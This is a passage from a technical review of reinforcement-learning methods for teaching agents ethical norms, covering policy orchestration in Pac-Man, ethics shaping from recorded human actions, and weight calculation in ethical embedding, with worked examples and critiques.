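Now π_R scores higher only if λ is below about 0.04. The norm policy's score still includes credit for eating the ghost later, because V_R is calculated as if π_R will take over on the next step. At most settings of λ, an orchestrator that learned these scores exactly would approach the ghost, back away at the last square and repeat this until the ghost stopped being edible.

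The actual agent's orchestrator instead estimates each policy's score as a linear function of the distance, which spreads the large penalty for the last step over the whole chase. As a rough approximation, suppose it gives every step of a chase equal weight. The reward policy's advantage in game points is 38 at one square, 34 at two and 31 at three, and adds up to about 247 over ten squares. Eating the ghost is then worthwhile if 247 · (1 − λ) > 930 · λ, or when λ is below 0.21. This threshold would be 0.14 for a chase of five squares and 0.26 for one of twenty. Noothigattu and colleagues do not report γ or the length of the chases, so this calculation shows only that the value terms could produce a shift of the observed size.

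### Values that assume the wrong future

The difficulty in this example comes from adding two values that rest on incompatible assumptions. V_C assumes that π_C acts from now on, and V_R assumes that π_R does, but the orchestrator may switch at any step. These assumptions are safe only at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where the same policy should always be in control.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) analyzed a more general version of this problem in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. Several learners, called advisors, each handle part of a task and estimate the value of every action for that part. An aggregator adds up their estimates and takes the action with the highest total. If each advisor computes its estimates as if it will control all later actions, the total is too high wherever the advisors disagree.

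This can stop an agent from doing anything useful. Suppose there are two goals worth 1 point each, and reaching either one ends the task. With γ = 0.9, each advisor gives waiting one step a value of 0.9, assuming the agent goes to that advisor's goal right afterwards. The values for waiting add up to 1.8, while going to either goal is worth only 1, so the agent waits forever. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor, and note that an agent can also keep moving among several states without reaching a goal, like the Pac-Man agent that keeps approaching a ghost and backing away.

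Attractors occurred in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with one advisor for each place where a fruit might appear. At γ = 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Reducing γ to 0.4 removed the problem, but the agent then had trouble detecting distant fruit when rewards were noisy.

Their preferred solution is for each advisor to estimate the value of what the combined agent will actually do next. They proved that this leads to the best overall policy if every advisor observes the full state. The Pac-Boy advisors observed only Pac-Boy's position and their own fruit, so the proof did not cover them, but the agent still played nearly optimally at γ = 0.9. Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had similarly concluded that adding separate values leads to the best overall policy if each learner uses Sarsa,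 but not if each uses Q-learning. Sarsa updates its estimates from the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning assumes that the learner's own best action will follow.

The same correction should help an orchestrator. V_C and V_R would become the norm reward and game reward that the orchestrated agent can expect, including the effects of its later switches. In the ghost example, V_C would include a penalty for approaching if the agent was likely to eat the ghost, and V_R would include no credit for a ghost that the agent was going to spare. However, these values depend on how the orchestrator behaves, so the designer would have to learn them again for each λ instead of retraining only the orchestrator. Even with the correction, the orchestrator could only choose between the two moves that its policies recommend, so the agent couldn't make a third move that would be better for both reward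 and norm.

### What the context gives away

The switching routine looks less impressive given the context the designers supplied, which contains only a constant and the distance to the nearest edible ghost. The norm can matter only when a ghost is edible, so the orchestrator didn't have to discover which part of the game the norm applied to.

The orchestrator also had very few routines to choose from. With two features and two policies, it learns four weights. Each policy's estimated score is a straight line in the distance, and two different lines cross at most once. So apart from random variation in the draws, the orchestrator can play π_R throughout, play π_C throughout, or use one policy below some distance and the other above it. The routine it learned is of the third kind, provided that the distance feature takes a suitably extreme value when no ghost is edible. Noothigattu and colleagues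 do not give that value.

They say they restricted the context on purpose to demonstrate this behavior, and that a designer could use many more features. The 2019 version omits the list of features, so its readers can't tell how much help the orchestrator had. If people can show a norm but not describe it, a designer may not know which features to include. Without the distance to an edible ghost in its context, the orchestrator would have no direct way to tell when to switch.

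### What an observer can see

Noothigattu and colleagues chose orchestration for its transparency. An observer can see when the Pac-Man orchestrator switches policies and can trace the switch to the distance of the nearest edible ghost. An earlier system by Laroche and Féraud chose one policy for a whole episode without considering the state, so it could not have switched when Pac-Man ate a capsule.

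Knowing which policy is in control explains only part of a decision. If π_C is in control and Pac-Man turns left, the observer knows that the norm policy chose the move, but not whether the move was meant to avoid a scared ghost, escape a dangerous one or reach a dot. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the policies themselves may be hard to interpret. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues add in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the ethical reasoning remains partly implicit and that the design doesn't justify its choices. They also doubt that it would stay reasonably transparent with a more complex set of norms.

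A record of which policy was in control can also point to the wrong cause of a violation. The reward policy, π_R, is in control until Pac-Man eats a capsule, so it determines where the ghosts are when they become edible. If Pac-Man is between two ghosts at that moment, π_C may take over in a position where every move risks eating one. The record would then show a violation by π_C, although π_R led Pac-Man there.

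In experiments on the same maze, Neufeld and colleagues found positions like this, where Pac-Man was trapped between scared ghosts, and cases where Pac-Man ate a capsule and a ghost in the same move. In those cases, the ghost was not yet scared when the agent chose the move, so a rule about scared ghosts did not apply. The orchestrator's context would miss these cases too, because the distance to the nearest edible ghost doesn't reflect this risk until Pac-Man has eaten the capsule.

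### A written rule in the same maze

Neufeld and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replication, although they did not rebuild the orchestrator. They wrote the norm as a formal rule and used it to filter the agent's moves. At each step, a theorem prover determines which moves comply, and an ordinary reward-trained policy picks the best of those. If no move complies, the filter allows whichever breaks the fewest rules.

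They tested the filter on two agents. One had learned to eat scared ghosts for points. The other had learned to avoid all ghosts because its training didn't distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones. Each row of the table gives averages over 100 games, and the last two rows show the policies of Noothigattu and colleagues for comparison.

| Agent | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
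| Eats ghosts, no filter | 87% | 1,503.5 | 1.70 |
| Eats ghosts, with filter | 92% | 1,211.67 | 0.00 |
| Avoids all ghosts, no filter | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.05 |
| Avoids all ghosts, with filter | 89% | 1,193.39 | 0.03 |
| π_R | not reported | 1,675.86 | not reported |
| π_C | not reported | 1,268.52 | 0.03 |

The filter lowered the first agent's score by 292 points. The agent lost 340 points per game by eating fewer ghosts, but it also won five more games in 100. Those extra wins added about 50 points per game, because a win earns 500 points and a loss deducts 500. These two effects account for almost the whole difference, so by complying with the norm the agent lost only the points it had earned by breaking it.

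The agent that avoids all ghosts used no filter, demonstrations or information about the norm, yet it ate almost as few ghosts as π_C. A low violation count in this maze is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned what the demonstrators were trying to show.

These results don't settle whether orchestration or filtering works better. Neufeld and colleagues compare their scores with 1,268.5, the score of π_C alone, not the orchestrated agent. The two reward-trained agents also differ by 172 points in the same maze, more than the 101 points that orchestration could have added to π_C. In practice, the filter requires someone to write the rule, whereas orchestration can start from examples.

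A written rule is also easier to revise. Neufeld and colleagues changed the norm to forbid eating only the blue ghost, and the agent ate one blue ghost in 100 games. The filter reports each violation, and they used these reports to identify four places in the maze where the agent might be unable to comply. They added a rule to keep it away from those places when a ghost was near, and it then ate no blue ghosts in 100 games. A change from one to none could be chance, but the reports led to a specific correction without retraining. Changing the norm in the orchestrated design would require new demonstrations, a new π_C and a retrained orchestrator.

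### Later ways of switching

An orchestrator doesn't guarantee how often the agent will comply. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) provides such a guarantee by switching less often. At the start of each episode, the agent randomly chooses either a policy that aims to satisfy a written constraint or a policy that learns to maximize reward, and follows it for the whole episode. If the agent chooses the constraint policy with probability 0.8, and that policy succeeds with probability 0.95, the agent satisfies the constraint with probability at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The agent uses only the constraint policy until it is confident that this policy succeeds more often than the designer requires.

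This bound would not hold for an agent that switches during a game, because π_C's success rate from the start of a game is weak evidence of its success from positions that π_R has created. Switching only between episodes avoids this problem, but then the agent can't pursue points freely in safe parts of a game and be cautious in the rest.

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) compares two ways for the orchestrator to combine the policies. One is a weighted average, and the other is multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's preference builds up as their attention moves between considerations. The agents had to reach a goal while respecting constraints learned from 200 demonstrations, again generated by a program. The agent based on the psychological model reached the goal in fewer steps at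 every weighting tested. It also incurred lower penalties and violated fewer constraints. How the orchestrator combines the policies can therefore affect both task performance and compliance, even when the learned constraints are the same.

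## How are human action frequencies turned into a reward?

An orchestrator needs a complete norm policy, so someone has to demonstrate the task while respecting the norm. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) proposes using recordings of people doing something else, which are easier to collect. Its method, ethics shaping, adds a bonus or penalty to the agent's reward based on how often people took each action in each state.

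### Norms from unrelated activities

The method assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever their goal. Wu and Lin give the example of a shopping robot. Recording many people in one supermarket would be difficult, but a designer could more easily collect data on people shopping or wandering in any commercial district. These people have different destinations, but nearly all of them will avoid stepping on a baby. The method covers only norms that apply regardless of the goal, such as helping injured people or not hitting animals while driving.

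Inverse reinforcement learning usually needs data from people pursuing the same goal as the agent. Wu and Lin object that such data are expensive, may reflect the habits of only a few people, and can teach the agent a poor way of doing the task. In ethics shaping, the agent learns the task from the task reward, so the people in the data don't need to be good at it.

### From counts to a human policy

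Wu and Lin take their formula from *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013). Griffith and colleagues designed it for a teacher who watches an agent and labels its actions "right" or "wrong". They assume that the teacher has exactly one best action in mind for each state and that each label is correct with probability C.

Suppose an action has r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If it is the best action, these labels have probability C^r · (1 − C)^w. If it isn't, they have probability (1 − C)^r · C^w. Dividing one by the other gives (C/(1 − C))^(r − w), so the evidence depends only on the difference r − w, written Δ(a) for action a. Since one action is best and all the others are not, the probability that it is a is proportional to

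C^Δ(a) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Recorded behavior comes without labels, so Wu and Lin treat each recorded action as one "right" label. They then subtract the average count for the state, which gives rare actions negative values, as if people had marked them wrong. The subtraction doesn't change the result, because it multiplies every action's score by the same factor. With or without it, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions is C/(1 − C) raised to the difference between their counts. Wu and Lin set C to 0.95 in all their tests, so C/(1 − C) is 19, and each additional person who chooses an action multiplies its odds by 19.

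Take a state with two actions, crossing a baby's square or going round it. Four people have been there, and all four went round. The counts are 4 and 0, the average is 2, and the values of Δ are +2 and −2. The scores are:

- Going round: 0.95² · 0.05⁻² = 361
- Crossing: 0.95⁻² · 0.05² ≈ 0.00277

Dividing the second score by the total gives a human probability of crossing of about 0.0000077, or 1 in 130,000.

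The agent's own probabilities come from its Q-values, with higher-valued actions getting more weight. If the agent crosses with probability 0.7, its divergence from the human policy is

0.7 · ln(0.7 / 0.0000077) + 0.3 · ln(0.3 / 0.9999923) ≈ 7.6

The next table shows how quickly the estimate approaches certainty.

| People who went round (nobody crossed) | Human probability of crossing | KL for an agent that crosses with probability 0.7 |
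|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.0028 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.00015 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.0000077 | 7.6 |

Four observations can't normally support such a strong conclusion. Even if one person in ten crossed babies, four people in a row would avoid doing so about 66% of the time. The certainty comes from the assumed value of C. With C = 0.6, the same four observations would give a crossing probability of 0.16 and a divergence of about 0.7.

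Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is infrequent. But in their test, where feedback was correct 80% of the time, assuming C = 1 happened to speed up learning, while assuming C = 0.55 made the feedback nearly useless.

### Bonus, penalty or nothing

People differ from the agent in many ways that have nothing to do with ethics, so Wu and Lin add a shaping reward only where the human policy is close to certain. They use two thresholds, τ_n near 0 and τ_p near 1, and two scales, c_n and c_p. Writing Pr_Q for the agent's probabilities and KL for the divergence of Pr_Q from Pr_H in the current state, the shaping reward for action a is:

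- **−c_n · KL** if Pr_Q(a) > Pr_H(a) and Pr_H(a) < τ_n. People almost never do this, and the agent does it more often than they do.
- **+c_p · KL** if Pr_Q(a) < Pr_H(a) and Pr_H(a) > τ_p. People almost always do this, and the agent does it less often.
- **0** in every other case.

The training algorithm, Sarsa, receives the sum of this reward and the task reward. Larger scales give the norm more influence relative to the task.

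In the state with the baby, the first two cases both apply. Crossing earns −7.6 · c_n and going round earns +7.6 · c_p, so when c_n and c_p are both 1, the agent earns about 15 points more by going round than by crossing. In a state without human data, all actions get the same human probability and the shaping reward is normally zero.

The penalty depends on how many people the data include. Each additional person who goes round adds about 2.1 to the divergence in the table, without any upper limit. With forty people instead of four, the divergence would be about 82. The penalty for hurting a baby would then be more than ten times as large on a busy street as on a quiet one.

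### Differences in counts are not frequencies

A larger problem is that the formula ignores proportions. Suppose 100 people reach a fork where both paths are harmless, and 52 go left while 48 go right. The difference is again four, so the formula assigns a probability of 0.0000077 to going right, the same as for crossing the baby. If τ_n is above this value, the agent receives a penalty for going right.

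More data makes this worse. If 100 people choose between two equally good paths at random, the counts will typically differ by about eight, and the less popular path gets a probability of around 6 in 100 billion. With 10,000 people, the typical difference is about 80. Plain proportions would be close to one half in both cases.

This weakens the case for using data from unrelated activities. Wu and Lin require people with diverse goals so that differences unrelated to ethics will cancel out. Those differences would cancel out in the proportions of people choosing each action, but the formula turns any remaining imbalance into near-certainty. Griffith and colleagues' assumption of a single best action made sense for a teacher judging one task, but it doesn't hold for people going to different places.

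A very low τ_n would help, since violations usually produce larger differences in counts than harmless choices do. However, the right threshold depends on how many people visited each state, and Wu and Lin use one threshold for all states, without reporting its value. A designer could use proportions with a small correction, such as adding one to each count, which would turn 0 crossings out of 4 into a probability of 1/6. The agent would then need about 100 observations with no crossings before it estimated that fewer than 1% of people cross.

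### Three simulated tests

Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping on three small tasks. They simulated all the human data with programs that moved at random or followed simple driving rules, with ethical rules added. For agents with and without shaping, they report results at the best settings they found for the learning rate, the discount factor and, where they apply, the two scales. The results therefore show what a well-tuned agent can achieve, and a designer would need some way to measure violations to tune one.

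In Grab a Milk, a robot starts in one corner of a 10 by 10 grid and has to reach a carton of milk in the opposite corner. It earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach it. The grid contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts the baby, while moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it. Neither affects the task reward. The simulated walkers had no destination. They avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones, each with probability 0.95.

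The shortest route takes 18 steps, nine in each direction, and there are 48,620 ways to order them. All of these routes earn the same task reward, no matter how many babies the robot hurts. In this test, the agent can often follow the norm without losing task reward, so even a weak shaping reward could make it choose a better route.

In **Driving and Avoiding**, a car travels faster than the surrounding traffic on a five-lane road where injured cats sometimes lie in its way. At each step it can keep straight or move one lane to either side. It loses 20 points for a collision and earns 0.5 for driving straight. The simulated drivers prioritized avoiding cats over avoiding other cars, with some randomness. The car may be unable to avoid both, because it only detects the nearest car and cat in its own lane and the lanes beside it.

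**Driving and Rescuing** replaces the cats with elderly people with dementia who are trapped in traffic. The car rescues them by driving through their position, which takes no time. This is harder than avoiding a cat because the car must be in the same lane as the person.

Wu and Lin show the results as learning curves and describe them without giving numbers. The table compares agents with and without shaping.

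| Test | Task performance | Collisions | Norm outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a Milk | Little effect on learning | None in this task | Fewer quiet babies hurt, more crying babies comforted |
| Driving and Avoiding | No significant difference | No significant difference | Significantly fewer cats hit |
| Driving and Rescuing | Slightly lower reward | Little difference | Significantly more people rescued |

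The slight loss in the last test is consistent with the task's design, since reaching a trapped person often means changing lanes, and the car loses half a point each time it doesn't drive straight. Wu and Lin also found fewer violations during training, because the penalties apply while the agent is still learning.

The shaped agent in Grab a Milk comforted more crying babies than the simulated walkers did. The walkers followed a local rule and helped only the babies they came across. The agent received a bonus for the same local choices. Reinforcement learning passes the value of that bonus back to earlier states, so the agent could plan a route past several crying babies, which it would not have learned by copying the walkers.

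The tests provide limited support for using data from unrelated activities. The walkers had no goals, and the simulated drivers shared the agent's aim of avoiding collisions. No test used people with a mix of goals, which is the situation the method is meant for. Wu and Lin compared the shaped agent only with ordinary Sarsa, so it's unclear whether a hand-written penalty or inverse reinforcement learning would have done better.

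### A bonus that is meant to change the best policy

Researchers originally used reward shaping to speed up learning. An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time, so the designer adds small rewards along the way. These added rewards can change which policy is best. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for riding toward the goal but lost nothing for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

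In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to prevent this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back, so going in a circle earns no net bonus. They proved that this kind of shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Any other kind can change it, unless the designer knows something further about the task.

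The proof relies on the potentials canceling out. If the agent starts in state s, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total shaping reward is −Φ(s). This lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

This guarantee is a disadvantage when shaping is meant to enforce a norm. Suppose a designer gives the baby's square a potential of −5 and all other squares a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the agent loses 5 points when it steps onto the square and gets them back when it leaves, so crossing doesn't change its total reward. Potential-based shaping could not even make the agent prefer the harmless routes among the 48,620 shortest ones, because every route that was optimal before would still be optimal.

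Ethics shaping must change the best policy to work, so it gives up this protection. In Grab a Milk, the agent's state includes only its position, not which babies it has already comforted. If the bonus for comforting a baby exceeds the reward lost by stepping away and back, the agent could earn the bonus repeatedly, much like the circling bicycle. Tuning c_p would help avoid this. Wu and Lin set the scales by trial, whereas ethical embedding calculates its weight.

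Griffith and colleagues had argued against converting human feedback into rewards. Their agent multiplies its own action probabilities by those of the human policy and rescales the results, which requires no trade-off weight. In the state with the baby, this would reduce the probability of crossing from 0.7 to about 0.00002. With a simulated teacher who gave perfect feedback after every action, their method improved on an agent without feedback by 77% of the maximum possible reward in a small version of Pac-Man, compared with 54% for reward shaping. In the game Frogger, the improvements were 45% and 11%. When the teacher commented on only half the actions and was right 80% of the time, their method still did better than reward shaping in Frogger, but the two did not clearly differ in Pac-Man.

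In these results, the teacher knows how to play the game. If the data come from people with other goals, an agent that multiplies the probabilities will copy everything they do, including their choice of destination. The thresholds in ethics shaping are meant to prevent this. Adjusting probabilities in one state also doesn't make the agent plan ahead to follow the norm, whereas the shaped agent did plan ahead with the crying babies.

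### A reward that moves with the agent

Most penalties in reinforcement learning are fixed, but the size of this one depends on the agent's current policy. The divergence falls as the agent learns to go round the baby:

| Agent's probability of crossing | KL from the human policy |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 |

An agent that rarely crosses therefore receives almost no penalty when it does. The bonus for going round shrinks in the same way. If crossing saves time, its value to the agent starts to rise again, and the shaping reward grows in response.

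For example, suppose crossing saves two steps, worth 2 points, and ignore any later effects of the choice. With both scales at 1, the total advantage of crossing is 2 − 2 · KL. If the agent chose each action with probability proportional to e raised to its value, it would cross 88% of the time without shaping and settle at about 19% with it. The shaping reward could not push the rate close to zero, because it shrinks as the rate falls.

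Wu and Lin's agent uses these probabilities only to calculate the shaping reward. Apart from occasional random exploration, it takes the action with the highest value, so it would go round in this example. It would cross if crossing gained it more than about 5.2 · (c_n + c_p) points, a threshold calculated from the divergence at the point where the two actions are equally attractive. With forty people in the data instead of four, the threshold would be about 58 · (c_n + c_p). The reward needed to outweigh the norm therefore depends on the scales the designer chooses and on how many people are in the data.

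A changing reward also makes training harder to analyze. The standard convergence proofs for Sarsa assume that the reward for a given step stays the same on average. Wu and Lin do not prove convergence for a changing reward, although their learning curves show no serious effect in these three tasks.

### Criticisms and later relatives

*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early survey, describes the method as a way to spare designers from needing ethical expertise. Later writers have mostly questioned the data. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*, point out that people sometimes drive too fast or act out of spite, and ask how far a dataset of human behavior reflects ethical behavior. Checking this means inspecting the data, which is tedious when the dataset is large.

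The count formula makes this objection stronger in some cases and weaker in others. If 5 people in 100 do something harmful, the formula reduces their influence to practically nothing, so occasional misconduct does little damage. But if 55 drivers in 100 break the speed limit, the formula gives obeying it a probability of about 1.6 in 10 trillion, and the agent would then receive a penalty for driving legally. The method needs most people to follow the norm in every state where one applies, which is a stronger requirement than good behavior overall.

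Vishwanath and colleagues found that most of the algorithms they reviewed do not specify who decides what is ethical. In ethics shaping, the majority of the recorded people decides this separately for each state. *MORAL* (2022), which introduces a method for combining several people's norms, criticizes ethics shaping for learning from only one expert. Wu and Lin's method can use data from any number of people, but it merges the data into one policy, so two groups with different norms are treated as one group with the larger group's norm. *MORAL* also objects that ethics shaping does not scale beyond hand-made features. Counting actions works only if people visit the same state repeatedly, and if the states were camera images, almost every one would be new.

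Chaput and colleagues add that the agent would need a new dataset and fresh training whenever social norms change. Wu and Lin had suggested a partial solution but did not test it. They proposed keeping only the most recent observations for each state, so that penalties disappear when people stop following a norm. This limit would also cap the size of the penalties. Wu and Lin present keeping only recent observations as a solution for temporally complex norms too, but it doesn't help with norms that depend on what the agent did earlier, such as returning something it borrowed. For those, the state has to include the relevant history.

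Ghasemi and Crowley criticize reward-based methods more generally for combining different moral considerations into one number. In Grab a Milk, comforting and hurting babies both count toward the same total, so a large enough bonus could lead the agent to step on a quiet baby to reach a crying one.

They see more promise in a related method called affinity-based reinforcement learning. Its penalty is λ times the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a reference policy, so a larger λ gives the reference policy more influence. Squared differences have an upper limit, which makes this penalty much less sensitive than the divergence to exactly how rare an action is. For an agent that crosses with probability 0.7, lowering the reference probability of crossing from 0.05 to 0.0000077 raises the squared difference only from 0.42 to 0.49, but raises the divergence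 from 1.5 to 7.6.

In a role-playing game based on *Papers, Please*, the agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ increased, approaching the reference policy's rate. Ghasemi and Crowley note that the game was highly simplified and that the results depended on the combination of λ and the reference policy. They also expect a suitable reference policy to be difficult to create for more complex tasks.

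## Which weight makes an agent put the norm first?

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar introduced ethical embedding in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The designer writes the ethical reward by hand, whereas ethics shaping learns the norm from recorded behavior. An algorithm then calculates how much weight the ethical reward needs.

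### One task reward and two ethical rewards

The agent receives three rewards at each step:

- R_0 is the task reward.
- R_N is negative if the agent breaks a norm and zero otherwise.
- R_E is positive if the agent does something praiseworthy and zero otherwise.

V_0, V_N and V_E are the expected discounted totals of these rewards. A policy is ethical if it maximizes both V_N and V_E. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest V_0 of all ethical policies. The task reward therefore matters only when choosing among ethical policies.

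The agent trains on a single blended reward:

R_0 + w · (R_N + R_E)

At w = 0 only the task counts, and a larger w gives the norm more influence. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the designer to find the smallest w at which every optimal policy for the blended reward is ethical-optimal, so that the ethical reward interferes with the task as little as possible.

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) explains how to write the ethical rewards. The designer lists norms that prohibit, permit or require certain actions, and rates how praiseworthy actions are on a scale from −1 to 1. Each broken norm adds −1 to R_N. R_E equals the action's rating if it is positive, so it rewards acts that are good but not required, such as charity.

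### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem applies to decision processes with finitely many states and actions. If at least one ethical policy exists, there is a positive weight w for which every optimal policy for the blended reward is ethical-optimal.

The proof considers only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A finite problem has finitely many of them, and at least one is always optimal. Each unethical policy has a lower ethical value than the ethical policies in some state, so a large enough w outweighs any advantage that policy has in task reward. Since the number of policies is finite, one weight is large enough to rule out all the unethical ones. The ethical policies all have the same ethical value, so the optimal policy is the one among them with the highest task reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*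 (2022) states the same result for a single compliance reward in place of R_N and R_E.

The existence condition is demanding because it requires a single policy to be best on both ethical counts. Suppose a robot can rescue people only by crossing a lawn that it must keep off. It can't both obey the norm and rescue anyone, so no policy is ethical and the theorem doesn't apply. With a large w, the robot would maximize V_N + V_E, and two rescues worth 1 each would outweigh a violation worth −1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues separated the two rewards to stop an agent from earning reward for praiseworthy acts while ignoring norms. But the blended reward adds the two together, so the protection comes from the existence condition.

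The number of policies also has to be finite. Suppose a car can exceed the speed limit by any amount s, gaining √s in task reward and incurring a penalty of s. With weight w on the penalty, its blended reward is √s − w · s, which is highest at s = 1/(4w²). This is above zero for every w, so the car always speeds.

### Why a nearly compliant rival is expensive

The required weight depends on which policies compete with the ethical-optimal one. Take three policies and a single norm:

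| Policy | Task value | Norm value | Blended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1 | 10 − w |
| B | 9 | −0.1 | 9 − 0.1w |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Policy A is best until w reaches 1/0.9, or about 1.1. B is best from there to w = 20, and C above that. The crossing point between two policies is the difference in their task values divided by the difference in their norm values. The Pac-Man orchestrator changed suddenly at a similar crossing point.

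C overtakes A, which breaks the norm most, at a weight of only 3. B is much closer to compliance, and C overtakes it only at a weight of 20. If B's norm value were −0.001, the required weight would be 2,000. The agent can therefore need a very large weight even when its best alternative barely breaks the norm.

The smallest sufficient weight also leaves little room for error. At w = 20.1, C's blended value is only 0.01 higher than B's, and an agent with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily settle on B. At w = 40 the margin is 2, and C still earns the same task reward. The theorem guarantees that the optimal policy complies, but training may stop at a nearly optimal one, so a weight well above the minimum seems safer for agents that learn approximately.

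### A policy that no weight selects

A fourth policy, D, has a task value of 7.5 and a norm value of −0.09. Ghasemi and Crowley say that one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of the other three dominates D, since A and B break the norm more and C earns less. But no weight w makes D the best policy, because its blended value, 7.5 − 0.09w, exceeds C's only when w is below about 5.6 and B's only when w is above 150.

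If we plot each policy as a point, with task value on the horizontal axis and norm value on the vertical axis, a weighted sum selects the point farthest out in a direction set by the weight. The line from B to C passes outside D, so D is never the farthest point. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the convex hull as the set of policies that maximize the weighted sum for some weight, which here includes A, B and C but not D. Singh and colleagues point out that trying every weight recovers only policies on the hull.

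An agent that can randomize could follow B in 90% of runs and C in the other 10%. This mixture dominates D, with an average task value of 8.8 and an average norm value of −0.09. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that when agents can randomize, every undominated policy is optimal for some weight. However, other policies may be optimal for the same weight. The 90/10 mixture is optimal only at w = 20, where B, C and all other mixtures of the two are also optimal, so training at that weight could produce any of them.

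Ethical embedding finds the required weight in three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull, considering only positive values of w.
2. Find the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical values.
3. Calculate the weight at which the better of these overtakes the other.

The first step is necessary because of policies like D, which has the second-highest norm value of the four. Comparing D with C would give a weight of about 5.6. But even at w = 6, B's blended value is 8.4 and C's is 7, so the agent would break the norm. The algorithm avoids this mistake because D is not on the hull.

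Computing the hull is also the slowest step. For a hull of n policies, it takes on the order of n · log n times as long as solving the problem with a single reward.

### The Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with a small grid game. Two agents walk to their destinations, and garbage blocks the path of the one on the left. The left agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. It loses 10 for pushing the garbage onto the other agent and earns 10 for pushing it into a wastebasket. The other agent follows a fixed routine, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still on the first step.

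The hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil: throws the garbage out of the way | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Civic: puts the garbage in a wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The required weight is (1.43 − 0.59)/(2.4 − 1.2) = 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 0.71 and trained the agent with Q-learning. Within 1,500 episodes its values settled at 0.59 and 2.4, matching the civic policy. This confirms the calculation in one small game, but they did not compare the method with any other. At w = 0.71 the civic policy's blended value is only 0.012 higher than the regimented policy's. Q-learning could detect this difference in a small grid, but an agent that estimates values with a neural network might not.

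The weight also depends on the discount factor, which was 0.7. The values in the table fit a four-step route for the uncivil policy and a six-step route for the civic one, which puts the garbage in the wastebasket on the fifth step. The bonus of 10 is then worth 10 · 0.7⁴, or 2.4. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same routes, the required weight would be about 0.36.

Changing the scale of the ethical rewards has a similar effect. The 2022 article reduces them from 10 to 1, which raises the required weight from 0.7 to 7. Its training section still gives the old weight of 0.71. On the new scale, the uncivil policy would be best at that weight. The section also reports the old ethical value of 2.4, so the run probably used the original rewards.

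### If the ethical reward came from demonstrations

In the same article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue against learning the ethical reward only by observing people. They share Chaput and colleagues' concern that people's habits may not be ethical, and add that observation doesn't produce an explicit statement of the norm. They consider both problems especially serious for norms that an agent must always follow, such as a shopping robot's rule against stealing.

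The theorem would still apply to a learned reward if the problem were finite, but "ethical" would then mean best according to that reward, including its errors. For example, the learned reward may cover the task as well as the norm, as it did in the Pac-Man experiment. If the whole learned reward had priority in that experiment, the agent would play almost exactly like π_C and use the game's own score only to break ties, so it would have little opportunity to improve on the demonstrators' play.

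Compliant policies often tie exactly under a hand-written penalty but rarely under a learned reward. Suppose two policies comply fully and have task values of 9.5 and 7. A hand-written penalty gives both a norm value of 0, so the agent picks the first. If a learned reward gives the first a norm value of −0.01 because of noise, strict priority picks the second. The agent loses 2.5 points of task value because of an estimation error, and the embedding algorithm would return a weight of 250 to enforce this choice. A designer could treat very small differences as ties, which amounts to capping violations.

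### Caps, strict priority and votes

Other arbitration rules make different choices among the four policies in the worked example:

| Rule | Choice | Task value | Norm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight below 1.1 | A | 10 | −1 |
| Weight between 1.1 and 20 | B | 9 | −0.1 |
| Weight above 20 | C | 7 | 0 |
| Cap of 0.09 on violations, single policy | D | 7.5 | −0.09 |
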